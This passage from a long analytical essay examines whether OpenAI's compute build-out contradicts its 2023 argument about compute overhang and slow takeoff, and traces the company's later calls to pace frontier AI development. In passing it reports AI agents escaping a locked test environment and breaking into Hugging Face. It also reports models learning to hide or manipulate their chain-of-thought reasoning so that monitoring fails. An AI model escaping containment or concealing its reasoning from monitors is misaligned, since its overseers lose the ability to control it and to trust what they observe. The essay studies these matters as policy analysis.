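He also thought OpenAI's case for gradual change did not support its actual pace. Following that case would mean releasing a model, then waiting until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4.

Another possible defence was that a careful developer should race now, build a lead of perhaps two years, and use it for safety work just before dangerous systems appear. Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small startups soon matched its image generator. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that all that work had only "moved everyone forward together".

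When the chip plan became public, Alexander estimated what future models might cost to train. *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* (2024) put the cost at $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, with a very unreliable guess of $2.5 billion for GPT-5. If each generation cost thirty times more than the last, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 about $2 trillion. That growth now looks too steep, since OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. But even $50 billion a year is hard to reconcile with the argument Alexander reconstructed on OpenAI's behalf in 2023, which relied on slow growth in compute to limit the pace of AI progress.

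The build-out also makes later restraint more expensive, because OpenAI needs very fast sales growth to pay for its data centres. Under a limit on training compute, OpenAI could still serve its existing models, but its sales forecasts presumably depend on better ones.

### Is the conduct inconsistent with the argument?

Critics often make three charges at once: that OpenAI's conduct does not fit its argument, that Altman never believed the argument, and that the argument was wrong from the start. Each charge needs different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

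To show inconsistency, critics need to establish that Altman presented the argument as a guide to OpenAI's decisions, that OpenAI's plans add to the supply of chips, and that he has not explained the change. They do not need to know what he privately thought. The first point is easy to show, because Altman said on Lex Fridman's podcast that OpenAI optimised itself for a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff.

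The best evidence that Altman planned to add to the supply of compute is a post he wrote the day before the Wall Street Journal's report, which *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* (2024) reproduces. He wrote that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres "than people are currently planning to build". His stated reasons were economic competitiveness and a resilient supply chain, and he did not mention takeoff. The result might still have been smaller than he intended. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues, largely on economic grounds, that efforts to change how many chips the world makes have less effect than people assume.

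After the deals of 2025, Lovely commented that his article had, unfortunately for everyone else, aged quite well. He cited up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals that OpenAI had "secured", though much of that total was in looser agreements. The deals are also a less direct example than the chip plan, because a new chip factory adds to the world's chip supply, while an order for a data centre may at first only take chips from another buyer. But over several years, orders of this size give manufacturers a reason to expand, and OpenAI is also designing its own chips with Broadcom. At least some of this very likely adds to the world's chip supply.

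Lovely ended his article by asking Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs. Altman did answer critics of the chip plan. Fortune (2024) quoted him as writing that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks. The critics in Fortune's story had called the plan showmanship or worried about its use of water and minerals, so he may not have had Lovely in mind. He did not explain in his reply what had become of the overhang argument. The charge of inconsistency is therefore strong against the 2024 plan and somewhat weaker against the later deals. The charge could hold even if Altman had honestly changed his mind.

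### Did Altman believe the argument?

Before the chip plan, a commenter in the 2023 discussion under *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* doubted Altman's motives and used the phrase "post-hoc rationalization". After news of the plan, another reader replied that rationalisation was a good explanation unless someone could say why a person worried about overhangs would speed up chip development. A third pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper described delaying the model's release to avoid accelerating the field, which counts against the idea that the company was trying to shorten timelines.

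Nate Soares had earlier written, in his *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, that one passage in Altman's draft struck him as a rationalisation for continuing the "fun/cool work" of making AI more capable. But that passage was about releasing models step by step, and he did not say the same of the overhang argument.

Only private records from 2022 and early 2023, such as messages, could prove that OpenAI chose its pace for commercial reasons and looked for a safety argument afterwards. Some of Altman's correspondence has come out in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted an October 2022 email in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, before a rival did. Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects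 to get funding. He was planning to hold off competitors less than five months before he praised coordination in public. However, he does not mention overhangs in the email, and a field with fewer well-funded developers might also have been easier to coordinate.

Other critics rely on Altman's reputation. Lovely counted the chip plan among examples of Altman being "not consistently candid", the phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed him in November 2023. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed a New Yorker article about Altman's trustworthiness and summed up his own view as "No trust." A poor reputation is a reason to look harder for evidence, but it cannot show what Altman believed about one footnote.

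Other explanations fall between sincerity and deceit. Altman may have found the argument plausible because it suited him, without working out what it implied for chip production. Or he may think that faster AI is good for people alive today, and accept more risk for it than his critics would. The public record is not enough to establish which of these explanations is right.

### Was the argument wrong from the start?

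This charge concerns the assumption that spare compute builds up whether or not anyone is developing AGI. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that a pause in large training runs would reduce demand for almost everything that drives AI progress. Companies would make fewer chips and invest less in improving them, and fewer people would enter the field, so the overhang at the end of the pause would be smaller than Altman's reasoning suggests. The essay cites the chip shortage of the time as strong evidence, since AI developers were already using whatever chips they could get.

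The essay also argues that an overhang does harm only if developers use it up quickly, within months. Suppose takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause. If developers needed two years to put the spare chips to use after a pause, safety researchers would have lost no time with the most advanced systems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that AI progress leads to further progress, because leading systems attract researchers and generate useful data. A pause interrupts that process too, so the field is less likely to catch up fully afterwards.

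A reader of *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* raised the different problem that developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on compute, so a very early AGI would have had plenty of room to grow. OpenAI's capacity grew 9.5-fold over the next two years, which supports this point. But that growth took two years of buying and building, while an AGI that found idle chips could expand much sooner.

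Settling the matter requires knowing how many suitable chips the world would have made without the AI boom. Ordinary progress in electronics would have continued to some extent. If computing became half as expensive every two and a half years, for example, the same money would buy sixteen times as much after a decade. But much of the growth since 2023 has come from companies spending far more on chips designed for AI, and that spending depends on AI's success. To that extent, moving early helped cause the hardware build-up it was supposed to prevent.

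Some of these criticisms weaken others. If developers need years to absorb new chips, as the 2023 essay suggests, then the chips OpenAI is adding are also less likely to cause a sudden takeoff, which makes Lovely's warning somewhat weaker. The claim that AI development itself drives chip production avoids this problem, because it undermines Altman's reason for hurrying without weakening the worry about what the first AGI could do with the hardware.

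## The case that building and using compute early keeps progress gradual

Defenders of an early start define overhang more narrowly than their critics do, as computing power that nobody has yet put into AI. By this definition, a chip used for AI as soon as it is made adds nothing to the overhang. They argue that developers avoid a sudden jump by using compute as it becomes available. One reader made a similar argument when defending Altman's chip plan in the discussion of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. He later admitted he might have taken the idea of overhangs too far, but much of his argument does not depend on the chip plan.

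### Catch-up growth

In his account, AI advances because computing gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, and researchers find better methods. He considered the falling price of computing more or less inevitable. A ban on large training runs would limit spending on them, but computing would keep getting cheaper, so developers could quickly make up the lost progress when the ban ended, which he called catch-up growth. One of his examples was a cap of 10²⁶ operations on any training run, kept in place for a decade or longer. By then, a rogue group that ignored the cap could easily build something much more powerful than anyone else had.

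Spending on compute early is supposed to give developers weaker systems to study before dangerous ones arrive. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that dangerous systems need a thousand times the compute of today's largest training run. Developers who triple their compute every year would reach that level in a little over six years, with about six generations of weaker systems to study on the way. Developers who keep their training runs at today's size for six years and then use all the available compute at once would reach it at about the same time, without having studied any of those intermediate systems.

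A participant who works on AI chips described a more extreme case. He imagined that investors had ignored AI for twenty years while the cost of computing halved every two to three years. Computing would then be 256 times cheaper, so hardware worth $7 trillion at the start would cost about $27 billion. Somebody would eventually train a large model on it, with no earlier failures to learn from. In the real world, he argued, developers put new chips into AI clusters right away and see how each larger system behaves before they have the hardware for the next.

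The reader thought gradual progress was safer because safety research is most productive when systems are powerful but not yet dangerous, and gradual progress leaves more time at that stage. He agreed that a pause just below the dangerous level would be safer still, but nobody knows where that level is. He also expected the first AGI to find fewer weaknesses that were easy to exploit in a world where less capable AI systems already managed people's money, defended their computers and did cutting-edge scientific research.

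This is a good argument against a pause that covers only the largest training runs. Other research would continue, and companies would keep buying chips for the models they already sell, so most of the overhang would still build up. A broader halt to AI research would leave a much smaller one.

The argument is weaker as a defence of making more chips. Steven Byrnes, who had argued that chips were the bottleneck, replied that a world with Altman's chip plan should be compared with one where OpenAI is also doing well but without the plan, rather than with one that ignored AI for twenty years. When he pressed the point, another defender agreed that the plan would speed up takeoff, but still expected takeoff to be far too slow to count as fast.

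To support his view, that defender assumed that one human-level AI would need twenty chips at $25,000 each, or $500,000 of hardware. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on chips and 90% of that went to AI, it could add 1.8 million such AIs a year, a small number compared with a human workforce of billions. But if only one in twenty of those AIs worked on AI research, the field would gain 90,000 researchers in a year, probably far more than the leading AI companies employ now. Growth that looks gradual across the whole economy could still be abrupt in AI research.

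### Christiano's slow takeoff

The reader also relied on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that takeoff will probably be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be an enormous upheaval. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

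Christiano's case for gradual progress depends largely on spending. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He guessed that this spending would grow into the trillions, and chip production would expand massively, before AI transformed the economy. He thought sudden leaps happen mostly in fields where people have spent little. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, made such a leap when a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. In his view, after an industry has spent trillions, the easy gains are mostly gone and one project can no longer get far ahead.

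Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field went from having spent $100 billion on research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds, which is similar to the catch-up argument.

In 2023 he proposed treating AI revenue as evidence on the question. He assumed that if takeoff is fast, AI's yearly revenue beforehand would peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. Revenue had already reached about $1 billion, which ruled out a third of the fast-takeoff possibilities and multiplied the odds of a slow takeoff by 1.5. By the same method, OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue in 2025 would raise the multiplier to about two. Byrnes objected that believing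 in a fast takeoff does not commit anyone to those odds. He noted that translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so it would have been unreasonable to expect AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. His objection undermines the exact multiplier, but Christiano's view still requires rapid revenue growth, while Yudkowsky's does not.

The build-out therefore makes the world look more like the one Christiano described, but this does not show that building more makes takeoff slower. He expected investors to spend heavily because weaker AI systems would already be useful, so in his account the spending is largely a result of gradual progress. If AI research has a threshold beyond which systems rapidly improve themselves, as Yudkowsky believes, large data centres will not remove it.

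Christiano and Altman also discuss different periods. Much of Christiano's slow takeoff happens before AI matches people, while Altman's footnote was about the period after the first AGI. Heavy spending on compute could produce years of visible progress before AGI and still leave the first AGI with a great deal of hardware to expand into.

### Hadshar and Lintz's reconstruction

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz wrote the most careful version of the defence in 2023, when they tried to set out Altman's reasoning in terms he would recognise as his own. Neither worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leaders, and neither fully accepted the conclusion. They added "continuous" to Altman's "slow" because a takeoff can last for years and still contain sudden jumps.

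They conceded that a late AGI would be better than an early one if the takeoff were equally slow and continuous in both cases, because people would have the same time during takeoff and more time before it. They argued for an early AGI because they thought it made a slow, continuous takeoff more likely. In their view, only a handful of fairly cautious companies would have to coordinate if AGI came soon, and the compute overhang was plausibly smaller in 2023 than it would be later.

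Like Scott Alexander, they saw that the trade pays off only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, and they gave reasons to think so. Researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to regulate in response to things they can see, and people would adapt by living with the technology. Nobody has measured the quantities involved, but readers of their post offered guesses. One guessed that a pause gains about six months now and loses three months later, in which case moving quickly is better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another guessed that it was worth ten for safety research, which would strongly favor moving quickly.

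They set one more condition, the hardest to meet. Short timelines with a slow takeoff could be the safest path available and still be far too dangerous. They wrote that for this path to be safe in practice, leading developers would have to recognise dangerous systems in testing, agree to slow down before releasing them, and use that time either to arrange a longer slowdown or to make AI safe. A company that builds early but never slows down has therefore followed only part of the plan.

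A reader complained that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. He preferred to describe the strategy as a bet on which world we live in, and illustrated it with made-up survival odds:

| | Companies accelerate | Companies do not accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff is possible and AI is hard to make safe | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter a great deal and safety is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
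| Average, if both worlds are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

Almost all of the advantage comes from the jump from 5% to 50%, which assumes that acceleration uses up overhangs. If acceleration mainly adds chips that the first AGI can take over, the 50% figure must be lower, perhaps below 5%.

Some people also reject the premise that a slow takeoff is safer. One participant in a related 2023 discussion worried that a slow takeoff would give companies more time to compete and more reason to release unsafe models. He tentatively preferred long timelines with a fast takeoff, whereas Altman favoured short timelines with a slow one.

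### Sudden money and unspent money

Hadshar and Lintz listed several ways the supply of compute could jump. Computing technology might suddenly improve, a moratorium could leave a large overhang, or there might be "discontinuous increases in the capital available for compute". The last possibility is a problem for defenders of the chip plan, because it means a sudden increase in capital could cause the jumps that early building is meant to prevent. Byrnes pointed out that the reader defending the plan had himself linked to Hadshar and Lintz, whose reasoning implies that more chips mean a faster takeoff.

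The critics' point is stronger against the $7 trillion chip project Altman discussed in 2024 than against the growth that followed. The project would have been a sudden increase in capital by almost any standard. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, which is very fast, but the company released new models along the way, so people had intermediate systems to learn from.

Defenders can also use the point about capital to support their case, because money that investors would gladly spend on AI hardware but have not yet spent is a kind of overhang too. If AGI appeared while spending on data centres was still small, companies and governments would have strong reason to invest trillions. One defender described Altman's plan as an early start on investment that the market would make anyway once AGI began to earn money. He thought starting early would make the increase gradual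 rather than sudden, although he admitted that a steep enough increase would be no different from a sudden one.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple model of this trade-off, with separate overhangs for investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, to estimate the maximum speed of takeoff. It also accounts for the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so the machines that trained the first AGI could run many copies at once. The result counts against the build-out, because if AGI comes soon, raising investment can greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff. This happens because developers can run more AI researchers at the start and because reducing one overhang enlarges the others.

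Unspent money has a clear advantage over installed chips because it takes years to turn into hardware, and others can see the factories and data centres being built. An AGI could use installed chips almost at once. Spending the money on chips looks reasonable while AGI is far away and developers still have several generations of systems to learn from, but much less so when AGI is close.

A writer who shared Altman's preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff reached a similar view in 2023. He thought faster investment in 2015 might have made takeoff slower, but by 2023 he wanted to slow progress because he believed takeoff had already begun. The argument for building early seems to apply only until a point like this, and nobody can be sure when it comes.

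### OpenAI's own reasons

OpenAI now mostly gives other reasons for the build-out. In its April 2026 post on Stargate, it wrote that demand for AI was growing and that the "only responsible way to meet it is to build more compute, faster." It added that bringing the benefits of AI to more people takes more compute. It also cited competition, predicting that the countries and companies able to expand their compute would help shape the future of AI.

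In that post, OpenAI used "responsible" to describe meeting customers' demand and its treatment of the places where it builds, with promises about jobs, water and local schools. It did not apply the word to the pace of AI development. Its claim that building is the "only" way is too strong, because in the same post OpenAI credits greater efficiency with lowering the cost of AI. Any company that runs short of capacity can also raise prices or limit use.

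The post also describes a cycle in which more compute produces better models, better models attract more use, and revenue from that use pays for more compute. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, made a broader version of this argument in a 2026 post for OpenAI that also covered chips, software and devices. She reported that Jalapeño, the first chip the company designed itself for serving models, had delivered more peak output per kilowatt than commercial systems in a public benchmark.

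This cycle partly supports the defenders' case. If customers pay for each round of construction, new chips are used as soon as they arrive and no large idle stock builds up. But nothing in the cycle slows construction, and it gives OpenAI a reason to build faster whenever its models improve, including at the stage where Altman, in 2023, wanted developers to slow down.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave an older reason for seeking more compute. He recalled that around 2017 the company saw several of its research projects keep improving as it gave them more computing power. It then sought much more compute than it had planned, believing this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier of AI research" and to influence the effects of AGI. OpenAI had therefore decided to pursue scale more than five years before Altman published his footnote. The overhang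 argument may have helped justify the pace, but it was not OpenAI's original reason for wanting large amounts of compute.

A wish to stay at the frontier is also a weak reason to expect gradual progress. It concerns OpenAI's position relative to its rivals, who can all reason the same way. If they do, total compute rises and no company gains much ground. Pachocki gave the same reason for OpenAI's focus on AI that does AI research, saying the company sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that he did not think greatly accelerating the field was the right collective choice.

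His observation that progress in methods tends to go along with access to compute does help the defenders. If he is right, building early would help use up the easy improvements in methods, as in Alexander's version of the argument, although the number of chips would still grow.

The compute-overhang argument is hard to find in these statements. Writing about the construction plans on his blog in 2025, Altman stressed revenue and the project's ambition. Friar's accounts in 2026 emphasised demand and efficiency, and the April post does not mention takeoff at all. Local officials, customers and investors read posts about data centres, so the argument's absence from them proves little. Pachocki's essay is a better test because its subject is the danger of rapid progress. The strongest reason he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. He did not mention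 compute overhang, and argued that developers should scale up only as far as their confidence in safety allows.

### A new meaning for "overhang"

The April post uses the word "overhang" with a different meaning. OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-5.5 helps close the "capability overhang", which it defined as the difference in productivity between "power users of AI" and everyone else. Elsewhere the term usually refers more broadly to the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. A better model may widen that gap, at least until people learn what it can do.

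Both uses of "overhang" refer to something available that people have not yet used. In 2023 Altman worried about hardware that a new AI could suddenly exploit. In April 2026 OpenAI was describing abilities that people could benefit from if they knew how. More data centres have a different effect on each kind of overhang:

| Overhang | What is waiting | Effect of building more data centres |
|---|---|---|
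| Compute | Chips that someone could switch to a new AI | Adds chips, though most may be busy |
| Investment | Money that investors would spend if AGI looked close | Uses some of it up |
| Software | Better methods that nobody has found | Probably helps researchers find them sooner |
| Capability | Abilities of existing models that most people do not use | Makes wider use possible, but people still have to learn |

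Closing the capability gap does not reduce the amount of hardware an AGI could use. One accountant might ask a chatbot to tidy up emails, while a colleague has it check a whole set of accounts. If the first accountant learns to do the same, the productivity gap between them closes, but the data centre still has as many chips as before. Heavier use might keep some idle chips busy, but OpenAI says demand already exceeds supply, so more demand would be a reason to order more chips.

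Even if customers were already using those chips, the owner might accept the lost revenue and switch the chips to running copies of an AGI if the copies were doing valuable research.

Wider use could still help with another aim of the 2023 post, giving society time to adapt. People who work with capable AI every day may be better prepared for the next system and notice sooner when something goes wrong. The reader who defended the chip plan made a similar point about a world already full of weaker AI systems. This is probably the best safety argument for closing the capability gap, and it would apply regardless of how many spare chips there were.

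## The case that the 2023 call was conditional and has now been renewed

Both readings so far compare OpenAI's conduct with Altman's overhang argument. On a third reading, based on the other half of the 2023 position, the call to limit compute growth, OpenAI has kept its word. On this reading, "At some point, it may be important" referred to a later time when the leading developers might need a joint limit, and OpenAI was free to build until then. In November 2025 the company began to write that such a time was getting closer, and by September 2026 its chief scientist was hoping for slowdowns across the industry.

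The wording clearly supports the claim that OpenAI promised nothing for the present. Whether OpenAI has renewed the same call is less clear, because since 2025 its leaders have talked about slowing several different things and suggested different people to make the decision.

### From a question to a petition

OpenAI returned to the subject in *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, within weeks of Altman's $1.4 trillion figure for the build-out. It wrote that safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as developers get closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. This was more specific than Altman's 2023 statement about slowing down at "critical junctures", which did not describe one. But OpenAI only raised the question of a slowdown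 and did not recommend one.

The rest of OpenAI's advice depended on how AI would develop. If AI turned out like earlier technologies, OpenAI expected ordinary policy to work, and it wanted minimal extra regulation for models about as capable as those available then. If superintelligence arrived with unprecedented speed, it doubted that typical regulation would do much and thought developers would probably have to work closely with several national governments. In either case, it wanted the leading developers to agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race.

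On 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI had "long believed" there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. Altman and his co-founders had indeed proposed one in May 2023. Altman and Pachocki wrote that the organisation should make it possible for the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society could keep up, but they did not say who would decide when a slowdown was needed.

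In the same post, Altman and Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. They were therefore asking for a way to slow AI development while working on the technology most likely to make slowing it necessary. They defended this work by arguing that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, is too hard to solve quickly without AI's help. Four days before the post, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had become the first leading developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

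In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. "Pacing" has since become the industry's usual word for slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

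Employees of the leading companies used the word in the title of a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 28 July. The statement has 1,386 signatories, including Pachocki; OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's May 2023 proposal and now runs his own company, also signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a tally from the day of publication, with 350 names from OpenAI, about 3.3% of its staff, and 546 from Anthropic, or 9.8%.

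The signatories made a single request, that Washington back work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

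OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, in words close to those it used in 2023. It wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate the development of new models so much that the world would need to slow the advance. More than three years after it first wrote "at some point", and a week after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI still did not say when that would be, but it now described what would make a slowdown necessary. Altman sounded more urgent the next day, when he told reporters that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with the White House. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios.

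Nate Soares, who had reviewed Altman's draft in 2023, called the statement decent "by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He thought the phrase "may need" was evasive, though he accepted that such hedges are usually needed to get signatures. Mowshowitz defended the caution, arguing that people who disagree about when to slow down can all agree to prepare for it, and that if nobody prepares, there will be no good way to coordinate when the time comes. That is a good reason to sign, but because people who disagree about when to slow down can all sign, OpenAI's support does not show what limit the company would accept.

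### September 2026

Pachocki went further on 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had common safety standards they had to meet before continuing. This was much closer to a call for immediate action, though it still left developers some time and ruled out only the highest speed.

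Pachocki wanted governments to turn voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (the company's own rules for models with dangerous capabilities), into requirements for continued development. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In February 2023, the only change of course OpenAI had promised to make by itself concerned releasing models, so this promise about training them is new. The promise is the best evidence for the third reading, although OpenAI would decide what "as needed" means.

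Pachocki's main worry was monitoring. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a task, and he reported that the company could rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI has to supervise, which may teach them to hide things. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. He expected confidence in monitoring to become the bottleneck on AI progress. This suggests that losing the ability to tell what a model is doing could be a trigger for slowing down.

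Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found Pachocki's essay circular because he supported slowing down but also saw a need for much smarter models to defend against dangerous ones. The two aims can be compatible if developers build defensive systems only as fast as their safeguards allow, and Pachocki warned against using defence as an excuse for recklessness. But he gave no rule for cases where the aims conflict, and any developer that did not want to slow down could say it was working on defence.

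Three days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer put much of this into policy terms. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that if developers could not meet a safety bar without slowing capability growth, they should put the safety bar first. Governments would set the bars, and the American rules would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. In May 2023 OpenAI had also wanted to exempt smaller developers.

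Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots, and safeguards against biological threats. None of them would limit the pace of development. The bills on assessors and auditors do follow up a February 2023 proposal for independent audits before new systems are released. OpenAI was thus supporting legislation on audits while its ideas for slowing development were still only principles.

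Altman also took up the voluntary route. Siddiqui (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed coordinating a safety pause with rival developers at a staff meeting that month. On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents.

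A week later, OpenAI made a more definite demand in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks, and developers use it to improve reasoning. The condition applies to every such run, so it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that the right time has come. How much it restricts developers depends on the standard the documentation must meet. OpenAI described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal, and was still working on a framework.

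### Limits relative to people

In its next major safety post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI described how it contains models during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse after release, all of which it can do alone.

Twelve days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed that all the leading developers limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out how this would work. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and before passing each one they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved or as people's own abilities grew. The first threshold should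 depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which was Pachocki's concern in September.

OpenAI favours comparing models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means roughly that the model has narrowed the next word down to ten equally likely candidates. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that no developer may go below without permission.

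Such a limit would restrict compute indirectly. With a given training method, larger training runs usually produce lower perplexity, so developers could not keep enlarging their runs indefinitely. Developers with a better method would reach the limit with less compute, whereas under a compute cap they could use that method to build a more capable model. However, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer might stay within the limit while its models became considerably more dangerous.

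Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not propose a score for the first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had been just as vague in May 2023, when it proposed a yearly limit on capability growth without suggesting a rate.

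In a policy paper on cybersecurity, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI promised that it would "soon" offer concrete proposals on pacing that combine joint action by developers with government measures. Altman has also described to employees three proposals that the industry has discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The Information expected OpenAI to find agreement difficult.

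### Did the limit on compute return?

The table compares the main statements with the two proposals of 2023.

| Statement | What would be limited | Who would decide | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Growth of compute used for creating new models | The most advanced developers, by agreement | "At some point" |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Yearly growth of frontier capability | Developers by agreement, with an international authority to enforce safety rules | The approach of superintelligence |
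| OpenAI, November 2025 | Development across the field, raised only as a question | Not specified | Getting closer to recursive self-improvement |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Frontier development | The world, helped by an international organisation | "When needed" |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Automated AI development at the frontier, once the tools exist | Not specified | Not specified |
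| Pachocki, September 2026 | Scaling | Developers at first, then auditors, governments or international bodies | Too little confidence in safety |
| Lehane, September 2026 | Development in general, including capability growth | Governments, with OpenAI also deciding for its own models | Failure to meet a safety bar |
| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Not specified | Missing safety documentation |
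| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Capability of superintelligence relative to people | Developers by agreement, with society deciding how far to go | Reaching a capability threshold |

The proposal to limit the growth of compute itself does not reappear in any of these statements. Pachocki came closest to it, because he thinks AI progress comes mainly from training on ever larger computers, and so for him slower scaling would mean slower growth in training compute. But he would tie the speed of scaling to confidence in safety, so training compute could grow as fast as before if monitoring improved enough.

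OpenAI has renewed its May 2023 proposal, which focused on capability and included an international body. It has also renewed Altman's earlier remark about slowing down at critical junctures, but not the February sentence about compute. One possible reason for the omission is that compute has become a poor guide to capability. In November 2025 OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI had been falling about fortyfold a year. That estimate covers the cost of getting results from AI, not the cost of training a new frontier model, but it shows how much can change without more hardware.

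A less flattering reason is that a company aiming for 30 GW would find a limit on compute inconvenient. It is impossible to tell from the statements which reason mattered more. It counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour that outside researchers with no data-centre plans to protect also think about pacing in terms of capability. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or across the world, build AI above a specified level of capability. They were looking for ways to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes.

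### A condition without a trigger

The weakness of the third reading is that OpenAI's condition had no specified trigger, so OpenAI could not break it. Building its data centres and never mentioning slowing down again would also have been consistent with "at some point, it may be important". Consistency with the 2023 wording is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI meant it. Scott Alexander made the same complaint in 2023 with his oil-company comparison.

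The Preparedness Framework provides better evidence, because OpenAI wrote down a trigger in advance and then acted on it. The framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model, and that it was introducing stricter security controls. A test result therefore changed how the company developed a model.

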